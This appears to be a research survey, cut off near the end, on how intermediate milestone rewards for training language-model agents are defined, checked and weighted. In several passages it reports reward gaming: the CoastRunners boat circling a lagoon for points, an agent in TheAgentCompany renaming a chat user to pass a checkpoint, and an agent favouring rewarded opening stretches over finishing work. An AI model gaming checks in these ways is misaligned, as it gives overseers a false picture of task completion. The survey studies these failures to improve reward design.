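# Where milestone definitions for agent rewards come from

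## What has to be decided before a milestone can be rewarded

Researchers now use "AI agent" to mean a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions. It reads a web page or terminal output, chooses an action such as a click or a command, reads the result, and repeats until it stops or runs out of steps. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. On long tasks, agents learn slowly from a final score alone, so many developers also reward milestones, which are intermediate states or events. The milestones may come from a person, a second language model that plans the task, expert demonstrations, the agent's own past successes, or the agent itself. The source affects which tasks can have milestones and which ways of doing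 a task earn credit.

### Why a reward at the end is a weak signal

Suppose a user asks an agent to open the first item in a GitLab to-do list. GitLab is a website where programmers store code and track work, and the to-do list shows items that need the user's attention. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action given what it has seen so far. For a language-model agent, the policy is in practice the model's weights, which training adjusts. The *state* is the condition of everything the agent acts on, including which account is logged in, which page is open, and what GitLab's database contains. The agent sees only part of the state, through *observations* such as a screenshot or the text of a page. The full record of observations and actions in one attempt is a *trajectory*, or rollout. An *outcome reward* is a single score for the whole trajectory, typically 1 if the item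 is open at the end and 0 if it isn't.

Opening a to-do item takes a handful of actions, but many tasks take far more. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts agent trajectories at 10 to over 100 turns and cites a software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64. Success becomes rare as tasks get longer. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) models a long task as a chain of $H$ steps. The agent gets each step right with probability $\varepsilon$, so it completes the task with probability $\varepsilon^H$. An agent that is right nine times in ten finishes ten steps about 35% of the time and fifty steps about 0.5% of the time. Real tasks usually forgive some mistakes, so actual success rates tend to be higher than this model predicts. A single score at the end also does not separate good actions from bad ones. In Zhang's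 example, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, makes the rarity problem easy to see. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times, and each attempt $i$ gets an *advantage*, which measures how far its reward $R_i$ lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G) + \epsilon}$$

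Here std is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with negative advantage less likely. If all $G$ attempts fail, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the update doesn't favor any attempt over another. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, calculate how often that happens. If a policy solves a task 5% of the time, all the attempts fail in $(1-0.05)^8$, or 66%, of groups of eight; at 1% the figure is 92%. A group with one success is only slightly more useful, because its seven failures get the same negative advantage whether they nearly finished or made no progress. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports a measured figure of about 40% of attempts with zero advantage in its training batches, though that includes groups where every attempt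 succeeded.

Milestones are one of several remedies. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists others: filtering out the useless groups, sampling more where it helps, building a signal from failed responses, or revising failures using known answers. *T1* (2026) describes switching to a training method that replaces the group average with a learned estimate of how promising a situation is.

Milestones can give failed attempts different scores. Suppose eight attempts at the GitLab task all fail, six after logging in and two after logging in and reaching the list. If each milestone earns the same reward, the two get an advantage of about +1.7 and the six about −0.6, so training favors the attempts that got further. If all eight stall on the list page, however, their scores are equal and every advantage is zero. GRPO therefore learns nothing from a milestone that every attempt in a group reaches,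 or that none does.

### Four decisions

Before any milestone can be rewarded, a developer has to decide what the milestones are, who or what writes them, how to check whether an attempt has reached them, and how large the reward for each one is. These decisions are easy to confuse, partly because one model can do several of the jobs involved. The GitLab example comes from *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a training method called MiRA. In that work, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the milestones and judged whether the agent had reached them.

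The *Tev* tasks of Hu and colleagues keep the jobs of defining milestones, grading them and setting their reward further apart. One task gives the agent six months of messy retail data and asks for a clean database. The milestones are conditions that the agent's output files should meet at successive stages of the work. A program derives those stages from a hidden, correct version of the data, without using a language model. A second program grades the files against the hidden version after every turn. It shares no code with the program that gives the final verdict, so a bug in one does not carry over to the other. The milestones have weights that add up to 1, and none receives more credit than the worst-graded step it depends on. Full marks on the milestones add 0.25 to the reward, and passing the task adds a further 1. A developer could replace the grading program with a language-model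 judge, or double the 0.25, without changing the milestones.

There are a few standard ways to check a milestone. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through screens, clicks and typing, divides rewards into fixed rules, such as whether an address is open or a field has changed, judgments by a language model, and scores from a model trained for the purpose. Rules are easy to audit, but they can only test what is observable. A language model will judge almost any milestone description, even when there is little evidence either way.

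Under GRPO, multiplying all milestone rewards by the same factor changes almost nothing in a group where every attempt fails, because the factor appears in both the numerator and denominator of the advantage formula and cancels. Once the group contains a success, the factor matters because it determines how close the reward for a near-miss comes to the reward for a success. Other training methods lack this cancellation, so the size of milestone rewards can matter a great deal in them. When Wang and colleagues varied only the weight on milestone progress, the agent succeeded on 30.9% of validation tasks with no milestone reward, 36.4% at a weight of 0.3, and 25.5% at 0.8.

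Where milestones come from is a question about the list of milestones and who or what wrote it. But a good list can still fail in training because the checker is unreliable or the reward for each milestone is too large. Disappointing results with planner-written milestones, for example, are weak evidence against planners until someone has ruled out both problems.

### States, actions and routes

Wang and colleagues' planner splits the GitLab task into four milestones: open GitLab and log in to the right account, go to the to-do list page, review the list, and open the first item. These are rather different kinds of milestone, even though the split looks obvious.

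In the worked example, the agent reaches the list by clicking the To-Do icon, which opens a page whose address ends in "/dashboard/todos". An agent could also type that address, or open the item directly from a link in a recent notification without seeing the list. A milestone defined as an action ("click the To-Do icon") rewards only the agent that clicks the icon. One defined as a state ("the to-do page is open") also rewards the agent that types the address. Neither definition rewards the agent that uses the direct link, although it has done what the user asked.

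A *route* is a way of completing the task, described by the states it passes through. A *required milestone* is one that every valid route passes through, and a *route-specific milestone* is one that some valid routes skip. Reaching the list is route-specific however it is worded. Being logged in is required, assuming that only the account's owner can see the item, but the wording still matters. In the worked example, the agent marks the login milestone as complete after opening the site's address, and cites no act of logging in. That is fair if the browser was already signed in, but a milestone worded as "enter the password" would not have been met. Opening the item is required because it is the goal, so rewarding it mostly repeats the outcome reward.

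Whether a milestone is required also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the smaller models are instructed never to navigate by the browser's address bar, while the large commercial models have a command that takes them to any address. The to-do page is much harder to avoid for a model that can only navigate by clicking. So milestones that are required for one agent may mark just one of several routes for another, even on the same website and task. Rewarding a route-specific milestone gives an agent some reason to take that route, though how far agents respond has to be tested.

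Inspecting the GitLab site can't establish whether an agent reviewed the to-do list, because reading the page leaves the database unchanged. In the worked example, the agent marks this milestone as done because its last reasoning step listed the items. A checker that accepts this is rewarding the written list, so an agent that copies out the items and ignores them gets the reward, while one that glances at the page and clicks the top item does not. The original instruction does ask the agent to "review" the to-dos, so the milestone is part of the request and the lack of evidence is a real gap. If the user only wants the first item opened, reviewing the list is just someone's idea of how to do that.

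The *Tev* tasks avoid most of this by scoring only the files. Hu and colleagues point out that two attempts that end with the same files get the same reward, even if they created them in a different order or with different code. This works because building a database leaves files behind. Many things agents do on websites, such as looking something up or comparing two prices, leave no files, so a milestone has to describe a page visited or a thought written down.

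### Coverage, precision and recall

*Coverage* is how far a set of milestones gives a signal, and it can be measured over tasks, valid routes or failed attempts. Coverage of tasks is the share of training tasks that have milestones. A list written by hand for the GitLab request doesn't cover other requests. Coverage of valid routes is the share of workable ways of doing the task on which the agent can collect the milestones. Coverage of failed attempts is the share of failures that the milestones can distinguish, and this is the kind GRPO is short of. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has a limit of this last kind, because an agent that cannot reach even the first milestone gets no extra signal and training falls back on the outcome reward.

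A milestone can be necessary for success and still not distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. For example, every valid route requires being logged in, but if the browser starts out signed in, every failed attempt meets that milestone too.

Two further measures compare the milestones with the outcome. *Precision* is the share of attempts reaching all the milestones that also succeed at the task. *Recall* is the share of successful attempts that reach all the milestones. Here is an invented count of 100 attempts at the GitLab task, with success meaning that the right item is open when the attempt ends:

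| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached all four milestones | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Missed at least one | 20 | 55 | 75 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Of the 25 runs that met every milestone, 20 succeeded, so precision is 0.80. The other five opened the right item but then clicked on to another page before stopping. Recall is 0.50, because 20 of the 40 successful runs lacked at least one milestone. Suppose that 14 of those 20 used a direct link and never saw the list, while the other 6 looked at the list and clicked the top line without writing anything down. In the 14 runs, the fault seems to lie in the milestones, which describe only one route. In the 6, it seems to lie at least partly in the checker, which could not detect that the agent had reviewed the list. Recall is the same whichever fault is responsible, so somebody has to read the trajectories to find out.

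Precision and recall also depend on which agent's attempts are counted. An agent that was rewarded during training for visiting the to-do page will probably visit it more often, and that alone will raise recall. Wang and colleagues computed both figures on attempts by an agent that had been through milestone training, so their recall may be higher than it would be for an agent without that training.

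High scores on both measures also don't mean that the milestones are useful for training. If the GitLab example dropped reaching the list and reviewing it, and kept only logging in and opening the item, all 40 successes would reach every milestone. Recall would be 1.0, and precision would rise to 40 out of 45, or 0.89, provided no other failed attempt opened the item. But the remaining 55 failures would differ only in whether the agent logged in. An attempt that reached the list and picked the wrong line would score the same as one that never left the front page.

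## Checkpoints written by people

People write milestones either for individual tasks or for a whole environment. For an individual task, an annotator can list what a good attempt should achieve, such as copying a certain code repository and then building the program in it. These checkpoints can follow the details of a request, but every new task needs its own set. For a whole environment, a programmer can write one detector that recognises events, such as picking up an object, in any task set there. The detector can serve thousands of tasks, but it recognises only the events its author thought of. Researchers have mostly used per-task checkpoints to score agents, and the better-documented training results come from detectors.

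### Checkpoints for one task at a time

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built *TheAgentCompany*, a simulated software company with 175 office tasks for agents. The agents browse copies of GitLab and other workplace sites, write code, and message colleagues played by a language model. For each task, the coauthors wrote an instruction, a list of checkpoints in plain English, and a way to test each checkpoint. In one programming task, the agent has to copy the code of the JanusGraph database, build the program, and launch it as a server that answers web requests. A short Python function tests each step. When work is too open-ended for such a function, such as finding the right finance director and settling an ambiguous question with him, a language model judges the result against a written rubric.

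Each checkpoint carries points according to its importance, and the score for an attempt is

$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5\cdot\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5\cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the attempt passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An attempt that earns three points out of four scores 0.375, and the fourth point takes it to 1. The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. Together these figures imply that its failed attempts earned about a quarter of the available points on average. So the checkpoints did pick up progress in failures, although an average can't show how many failures scored nothing at all.

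Live websites are harder to annotate than a simulated office, because nobody can reset them or inspect their databases. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) handle this with "key nodes", which they intend as required milestones. Their example is finding top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The key nodes are reaching the page of upcoming films, then filtering by genre and sorting by popularity in either order. A user can reach the page from the home page or a search engine.

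An annotator finds the key nodes by doing the task in a browser while a plugin records every click and entry, then marking the steps that seem indispensable. Each key node has a test, which where possible checks the page's address, since addresses tend to change less than buttons do when a site is redesigned. For a request to find parking with free wi-fi on Yelp, for example, the test checks that the address contains "WiFi.free". Two other people review each task. Pan and colleagues started with 780 tasks from Mind2Web, an older set of recorded web tasks. They dropped 96 that no longer worked. They dropped another 142, nearly a fifth of the original set, because the request was ambiguous or the key nodes were hard to define, even though annotators could see the site and try the task. That left 542 tasks with 2,439 key nodes.

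*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels subgoals across nine environments, including household simulators, text games, and websites. For "clean an egg and put it in the microwave", the subgoals are opening the fridge, taking the egg, cleaning it in the sink, and putting it in the microwave. An agent's *progress rate* is the highest share of the subgoals it has matched so far, so opening the fridge raises the rate from 0 to 0.25. The rate never falls, and opening the fridge again doesn't raise it.

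An agent looking for an egg needs to open the fridge only if the egg is in there, so opening the fridge can't always be a required milestone. Ma and colleagues edited the problems until each had a single valid sequence of subgoals, rather than looking for subgoals that would hold on every route. They report that this changed only 5% of the original problems. An agent can still take extra steps between subgoals without losing credit. The edit makes the labels correct, but it removes tasks with several good routes, where it would be most useful to know how human-written milestones behave.

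### Whether anyone trains on them

All three sets of checkpoints were made for scoring agents, and published work that trains on them seems to be rare. *WebCanvas* sets aside 438 of its tasks as a training split, but Pan and colleagues use it only for evaluation and for an experiment that involves no training. In that experiment, they gave GPT-4 a description of each task's key nodes and had it tell the agent, after every action, how far it had got. When GPT-4 also chose the actions, the share of key nodes reached rose from 46.9% to 52.3%, but the share of tasks with every key node reached fell from 16.9% to 12.3%. That fall is about six of 130 tasks, so it may be chance. Still, better feedback about milestones did not produce more finished tasks, though Pan and colleagues describe the result as an improvement.

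The work closest to training on per-task checkpoints is *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), from Surge AI, a company that sells human-made training data. Mehta and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional seller of computer parts. Experts wrote criteria for each task, for example that the response should identify a power supply too weak for the graphics card. A language model judged the agent's final response, and the reward was the share of criteria the response met. The pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Mehta and colleagues credit the design and realism of the tasks as well as the criteria, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the criteria.

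These criteria give partial credit for what the answer contains, but not for the steps that led to it. An agent that looks up the right order and then writes a poor reply gets nothing for the lookup unless the reply mentions it. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, August 2026), a later paper from the same team, describes training an agent on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files, and similar tools. A program counted how many conditions the final files and settings met. An earlier version also rewarded prefixes (opening stretches of an attempt), but the agent learned to do well on those stretches instead of finishing the work, so the final version gives one reward per attempt.

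That reward also gives at least 0.40 to any attempt in which the agent makes six tool calls, uses more than three different tools, and stops normally. Such an attempt scores the same whether it meets none of the conditions or 30% of them. Mehta and colleagues report that 82.7% of tasks yielded some reward in four attempts, against 16.8% with a full pass, but an attempt could earn some of that reward just by using tools. The share of tasks that earned reward for meeting conditions must have been lower than 82.7%, but the paper does not report it.

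A direct test would train the same agent with and without milestones that a person wrote for each task. The ADMIRE paper, whose method draws milestones from an agent's own successes, does include human-written milestones as a comparison.

### One detector for many tasks

Detectors remove the need to annotate every task. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, May 2026) describes BEACON, a training method that uses a detector in each of three text environments. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores such as heating or cleaning an object. In WebShop, it searches 1.18 million items for a product that fits a description. In ScienceWorld, it runs simulated experiments, such as measuring a melting point. According to the main text, the detector needs no "manual annotation" because it reads changes that the environment already reports.

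Nobody has to label individual attempts, but somebody decided which changes count as milestones. In ALFWorld, the detector matches patterns in the environment's replies, such as a successful pick-up or a heated object. In WebShop, it detects moves to pages that bring the agent closer to the product. Wang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that designing these detectors requires domain knowledge. ScienceWorld comes with subgoals written by its own designers. Ma and colleagues had found those subgoals too sparse and too unevenly weighted for measuring progress, and wrote new ones. BEACON used the original subgoals with a small model and still more than doubled GRPO's success rate on ScienceWorld, from 21.1% to 45.3%. Subgoals that measure progress poorly can evidently still help in training.

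BEACON cuts each attempt into *segments* that end whenever the agent reaches a milestone. If milestone $k$ arrives at step $t_k$, the action at step $t$ in the segment leading up to it earns

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R_{\text{ms}}\cdot\gamma^{\,t_k-t} & \text{if the agent reached milestone } k\\ 0 & \text{if the attempt ended first}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_{\text{ms}}$ is the reward for a milestone, and $\gamma$, set to 0.95, shrinks it for actions further back. The method then compares each action's reward with the average reward per step among attempts at the same task that reached the same milestone:

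$$A^{\text{seg}}_{i,t} = r_t - \text{average reward per step in segment } k$$

It multiplies this by a weight, set to 1, and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the final outcome.

Suppose $R_{\text{ms}}$ is 1, and two attempts pick up the egg, one in three steps and the other in eight. The three actions in the quick attempt earn about 0.90, 0.95, and 1. Rewards in the slow attempt climb from 0.70 to 1. The average across the two attempts is just under 0.90, so all three quick actions are above it, but only the last three of the slow attempt's eight actions are. The segment term therefore favours reaching a milestone quickly. If only one attempt reaches the milestone, its positive and negative values cancel out over the segment, so BEACON doesn't give an attempt extra reward just for going further than the others.

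Before testing BEACON, Wang, Yan and colleagues measured how much partial progress went unrewarded under GRPO. In ALFWorld, between 39% and 47% of training attempts reached at least one milestone and then failed, so they earned no reward. BEACON raised what the paper calls effective sample utilization from 23.7% to 82.0%. The 23.7% figure probably understates what GRPO can learn from, because it is close to the share of attempts that fully succeeded, and failures in a group with a success also affect training. Late in training, about 55% of GRPO's samples had an advantage near zero, compared with about 10% of BEACON's. Some of the improvement also comes from better performance, since an agent that succeeds more often wastes fewer attempts.

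After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks with BEACON and 72.8% with GRPO. When Wang, Yan and colleagues trained it to imitate ideal solutions, it completed 43%. They take the gap between BEACON and imitation as evidence that BEACON does more than copy a prescribed solution. That seems right, but GRPO also beat imitation by almost 30 points without any milestones, so the gap mostly shows the value of practice. The comparison with GRPO is better evidence for milestones. BEACON's lead over GRPO was largest on "long" tasks, where it completed 92.9% and GRPO completed 53.5%. Those figures match the ones for a single type of chore, picking up two objects, so the result for long tasks may reflect only that chore.

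### What happens when the milestones are wrong

Wang, Yan and colleagues also damaged the milestones on purpose and switched off parts of the method. These are the success rates of the small model:

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Half the milestones missing | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Random points in the attempt as milestones | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| Reward only for the action that reaches a milestone ($\gamma=0$) | 81.2% | 62.1% |
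| Equal reward for every action in a completed segment ($\gamma=1$) | 71.8% | 64.1% |
| No comparison of final outcomes | 23.4% | 67.9% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |

Each figure comes from one training run and 128 test attempts, so differences of a few points could be chance. Random milestones were about as good as none, so their placement matters, and merely cutting attempts into pieces does little. Removing half the milestones lowered scores by 7 to 9 points but left BEACON well ahead of GRPO, which suggests the method can still help when a detector misses some events.

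Neither test uses the kind of mistake a person is likely to make. A person might require an unnecessary page visit, or write a pattern that also matches a failed action. Such a milestone would reward the same wrong thing in every attempt, whereas random points reward nothing in particular. The experiments don't show how much damage a plausible but mistaken milestone does.

Setting $\gamma=1$ is a useful check on the formula. Every action in a completed segment then earns the same amount, which equals the average, so the segment term is zero everywhere. BEACON should then behave like GRPO, and on ALFWorld it did. On WebShop, BEACON scored 7 points higher than GRPO. The formula does not explain that gap, but it is within the noise of 128 attempts.

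Even well-chosen milestones can be a poor substitute for checking whether the agent finished the task. When Wang, Yan and colleagues removed the comparison of final outcomes, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, far below GRPO. They explain that the remaining reward can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. On WebShop, where reaching the milestones lines up better with buying the right product, the same change caused a drop of only about 8 points.

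### Paying once or paying repeatedly

People wrote milestone detectors for agents before language models became agents. The best-known example is the search for diamonds in the video game Minecraft. The player must chop wood, make planks and sticks, build a crafting table, and work through wooden, stone, and iron pickaxes before mining a diamond. An agent acting at random will almost never complete the whole chain. *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019) turned this task into a benchmark that rewards the agent the first time it obtains each item. A log earns 1 point, an iron pickaxe 256, and a diamond 1,024. The rewards for all the earlier items add up to 547, about half the reward for the diamond.

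Later work kept the chain but changed the rewards. In *Video PreTraining* (VPT), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) first trained an agent to imitate people in online videos, then rewarded it for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent could earn rewards for several units of items needed in bulk, such as logs, up to a fixed number. It made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, whereas an agent without the video training earned almost nothing from the same rewards. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) gave a reward of 1 for each of twelve items, once per game. Their agent, DreamerV3, learned to find diamonds with no human demonstrations, but people still supplied the list of items, so the result depended on human knowledge of the route.

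Human-written rewards can go badly wrong. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained on the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20% more than human players on average.

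CoastRunners differs from the Minecraft chain in that its milestones can be rewarded more than once. In the lagoon, the agent's reward grew for as long as it kept circling. DreamerV3's version of Minecraft gives no reward for a second log, so the agent can get more only by moving along the chain. Even though a diamond provides just a twelfth of DreamerV3's total item reward, the agent still has a reason to look for one after collecting everything else. *MineRL* also has a variant that uses the same list of items but rewards the agent every time it obtains one. In principle, an agent there could place a block of cobblestone and mine it again for more reward.

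Rewarding a milestone once does not make it required. Minecraft players sometimes find iron pickaxes, or even diamonds, in village chests. An agent that opened the right chest would reach the goal without earning the rewards for the items it skipped.

### What human authors contribute and what they miss

A person who knows the work can write a checkpoint that no general detector would contain. Any program can detect that a chat message was sent, but someone has to know the company to specify which finance director should receive a particular expense question. People can also review one another's checkpoints. For every task, Xu and colleagues required a screenshot proving that a correct attempt could get full marks. Lead authors reviewed the code, and someone who hadn't written the task checked whether the points reflected each checkpoint's importance. The whole project, including these checks,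 took about 3,000 person-hours.

Readable checkpoints matter because agents find odd ways to pass them. In one *TheAgentCompany* task, the agent couldn't find the right person in the company chat, so it gave another user that person's name. The agent would have passed a checkpoint that tested only the recipient's name. A reviewer can spot this flaw by reading a few lines of code and fix it without retraining a model to judge differently.

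The main weakness is that annotators tend to write down their own way of doing a task. Pan and colleagues define key nodes as indispensable, but acknowledge that annotators may not think of every path and that correct attempts can lose credit as a result. This can easily happen because each annotator marks the steps on a recording of one attempt. Reviewers help only if they think of a different route. The annotations can therefore be too narrow regardless of what the agent does. Whether training then holds agents to human strategies is a separate question.

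Benchmark designers have found partial remedies. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long tasks on a desktop computer, averages 27.25 checkpoints per task and tests them against the final state of the machine, in no fixed order. An agent can therefore edit a file before or after sending an email, or use a different program. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), which adapts the scheme of Xu and colleagues to finance, also ignores order and adds a "make-good" rule for some tasks. Under this rule, if the final spreadsheet is correct, the agent gets credit for reading the input files even if the expected trace of reading them is missing.

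Final-state tests miss web actions that leave no trace in the final state. Pan and colleagues checked their 104 test tasks and found that reaching the last key node was enough to establish success in only 46. The make-good rule corrects the scores of successful attempts, but not those of failed attempts that took an unlisted route, and milestones are most useful in training when attempts fail.

Developers with new tasks also have to pay for new checkpoints, because they can't reuse the ones written for existing benchmarks. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) points out that schemes such as AgentBoard and WebCanvas were generally created together with their benchmarks. A detector can work on new tasks if they are in the same environment and consist of the same kinds of event. BEACON's ALFWorld detector would work for a new heating task, but not for an agent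 filling in a tax form.

Checkpoints can also stop working as websites change. Roughly a year after the release of Mind2Web, Pan and colleagues removed 96 expired tasks, 12% of their sample. Over three months, 7 of their own 542 tasks expired, and the recorded steps for another 11 no longer matched the site. To catch these failures, they replay the recordings on a schedule and alert a person when one breaks. Repairing a task took about half as much human work as annotating it. *Region4Web* (2026) notes that the original pages can't be recovered, because the raw data for these tasks contains page addresses but not copies, and the pages have since changed.

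Xu and colleagues keep their checkpoints working by hosting their own copies of the sites, but the agent then practises on software that may fall behind what people use.

The harm from a decayed checkpoint depends on how it fails. If a page no longer exists, no attempt can earn the reward for reaching it. Under GRPO, that checkpoint stops distinguishing between attempts, but the others still work. If success requires passing every checkpoint, however, every attempt now counts as a failure. A redesign does more harm if it breaks the test for one route but not for another. Attempts that take the working route then score higher only because the test still works for them, and training favours them until somebody notices.

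## Milestones proposed by a language-model planner

A language model can write milestones for a task that nobody has annotated, even on a recently redesigned website. This model, called the *planner*, splits the task into subgoals, while training adjusts a separate model, the policy. The best-documented case is MiRA, the Google DeepMind method behind the GitLab example. In MiRA's own test, about four in ten successful attempts missed at least one of the planner's subgoals, but rewarding progress through the subgoals still raised the agent's success rate by about 8 percentage points.

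### From game goals to web tasks

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of the idea, called ELLM. The agent played Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. A program described the agent's situation in words, and a language model suggested sensible things to do next, such as cutting down a nearby tree. A second program described what the agent had just done. If that description was close enough in meaning to a suggestion, the agent earned a reward, at most once per suggestion in each game.

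These suggestions were meant to make the agent's exploration more sensible. They were not milestones toward an assigned task, because the agent had no task at this stage. Du and colleagues found that agents trained this way learned more of the game's useful behaviours than agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations.

Later work gave the language model a specific task to break down. In *Words as Beacons* (2024), by Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues, a language model "teacher" proposes subgoals, such as reaching an object, and a "student" agent earns a reward for achieving them. The student is a small network that learns to navigate MiniGrid, a set of grid-shaped rooms with keys and locked doors. After training, it acts without the teacher. *Words as Beacons* reports that the student learned up to 30 to 200 times faster than agents trained with earlier methods for sparse rewards.

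A grid world is an unusually easy setting for a planner, because a short text can list everything in the rooms and a few lines of code can check whether the student has picked up the key. On a website, a planner typically sees only one of many pages, and somebody has to build a checker for the milestones it proposes.

### How MiRA turns a list into a reward

Wang and colleagues designed MiRA after looking at how web agents fail. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort failed attempts into types. In the largest group, which made up between 42% and 49% of failures in the models they examined, agents got stuck midway and repeated the same few actions. Such agents have often done part of the task correctly, so rewarding partial progress seemed a natural remedy.

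Gemini 2.5 Pro generates the milestones from the task and a screenshot of the starting page. The prompt specifies exactly four steps and includes two worked examples for each category of website. The examples are shuffled so that the model uses the meaning of the task instead of copying a fixed sequence. For the request "Tell me the grand total of invoice 000000002", the planner's steps are to go to the invoices section, search for the invoice, open it, and identify the total.

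Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks the record of an attempt and marks which subgoals are complete after each step. A separate model, trained for an earlier web-agent project called WebRL, judges whether the whole task succeeded. MiRA takes its progress labels only from attempts that this second model judges successful.

A list of completed subgoals would give a score that jumps at four moments and stays flat in between. MiRA smooths it. If there are $K$ subgoals, and the agent completes number $j$ at step $t_j$ and the next at step $t_{j+1}$, the progress label at a step $t$ between them is

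$$p_t = \frac{1}{K}\left(j + \frac{t - t_j}{t_{j+1} - t_j}\right)$$

The label therefore rises linearly from one completion to the next. In the method's worked example, the agent completes three subgoals, at steps 2, 4, and 6. It then spends three more steps scrolling, checking, and exiting, so the attempt ends at step 9. If the label reached 1 at step 6, the last three steps would earn nothing. MiRA avoids this by stretching the final rise to the end of the attempt. At step 7, the label is $\frac{1}{3}(2 + \frac{3}{5})$, or 0.87.

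These labels exist only for finished, successful attempts, but MiRA must also score failed attempts during training. It therefore trains a *progress critic* to predict the label from the task, the current page, and the actions so far. The critic is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a number between 0 and 1. Its first training data came from two earlier agents' attempts at 1,237 tasks. Wang and colleagues dropped successful attempts that took 15 or more steps or repeated an action more than five times. They continue to update the critic as the agent improves.

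The agent's reward at each step is the ordinary outcome reward $r_t$ plus a share of the change in predicted progress:

$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\,[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)]$$

Here $P$ is the critic's prediction, $s_t$ is the situation before the step, and $\alpha$ is the weight on progress, set to 0.3. If the critic reproduced the labels in the worked example exactly, the agent would earn these amounts:

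| Steps | What happens | Progress label at the end | Extra reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Completes subgoal 1 at step 2 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 3–4 | Completes subgoal 2 at step 4 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 5–9 | Completes subgoal 3 at step 6, exits at step 9 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The extra rewards add up to 0.3, on top of the reward of 1 for success. An agent that completed two subgoals and then ran out of steps would earn 0.2 instead of nothing.

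The agent also loses reward when its progress falls, so it loses roughly as much by leaving a page as it gains by returning. This matters for the problem seen in CoastRunners, where a boat could collect the same targets forever.

The protection isn't complete, however. In reinforcement learning, adding a reward of the form $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ is known to leave the best policy unchanged, where $\Phi$ is any fixed measure of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount that shrinks later rewards. MiRA's formula leaves out $\gamma$, which is 0.9 in the experiments, and the critic keeps changing. If one step gains 0.10 and the next gives it back, the loss counts for only 0.09 after discounting, so the detour earns 0.01. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that practical methods like theirs give up the strict guarantee, but they also write that the extra reward does not distort the best policy.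 There is reason to doubt the second claim, because when they weighted the progress reward more heavily, success fell well below the level without it.

A second critic, trained only on success and failure, estimates the chance that the agent will complete the task from its current state. MiRA makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed it were higher than this estimate. Wang and colleagues repeat the cycle for six rounds and choose many of each round's tasks because they resemble ones the agent has just failed.

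### Whether the subgoals track success

Wang and colleagues tested the subgoals by comparing them with the final outcomes of a set of attempts. Precision was 0.79. Recall was 0.60, so about 40% of successful attempts missed at least one subgoal.

The paper explains the recall figure by saying that the agent "occasionally finds valid alternative paths" around a subgoal, but the misses make up two in five successes, which is more than occasional. Some of the misses may also be errors by the checker, and the paper doesn't mention anyone reading the attempts to find out.

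The paper doesn't report the counts either, but the unrounded figures fit 48 attempts that completed every subgoal and 63 that succeeded, with 38 doing both. If those were the counts, chance alone could move recall by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

For training, MiRA uses the share of subgoals completed, which agreed better with success. Its AUROC was 0.84, meaning that a randomly chosen successful attempt has a larger share of completed subgoals than a randomly chosen failed one about 84% of the time, with ties counted as half. Kendall's tau was 0.46. Tau is the proportion of pairs of attempts that the two measures rank the same way, minus the proportion they rank in opposite ways, with some adjustment for ties. Ties are common because success has only two values and there are few subgoals, so tau would fall short of 1 even for a very good measure. The chance of success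 also rose with each additional subgoal completed.

There are several reasons to think that these figures flatter the planner:

- The attempts came from an agent already trained with MiRA, so the figures for other agents are unknown.
- Wang and colleagues revised the planner's prompt until it did well in this kind of validation.
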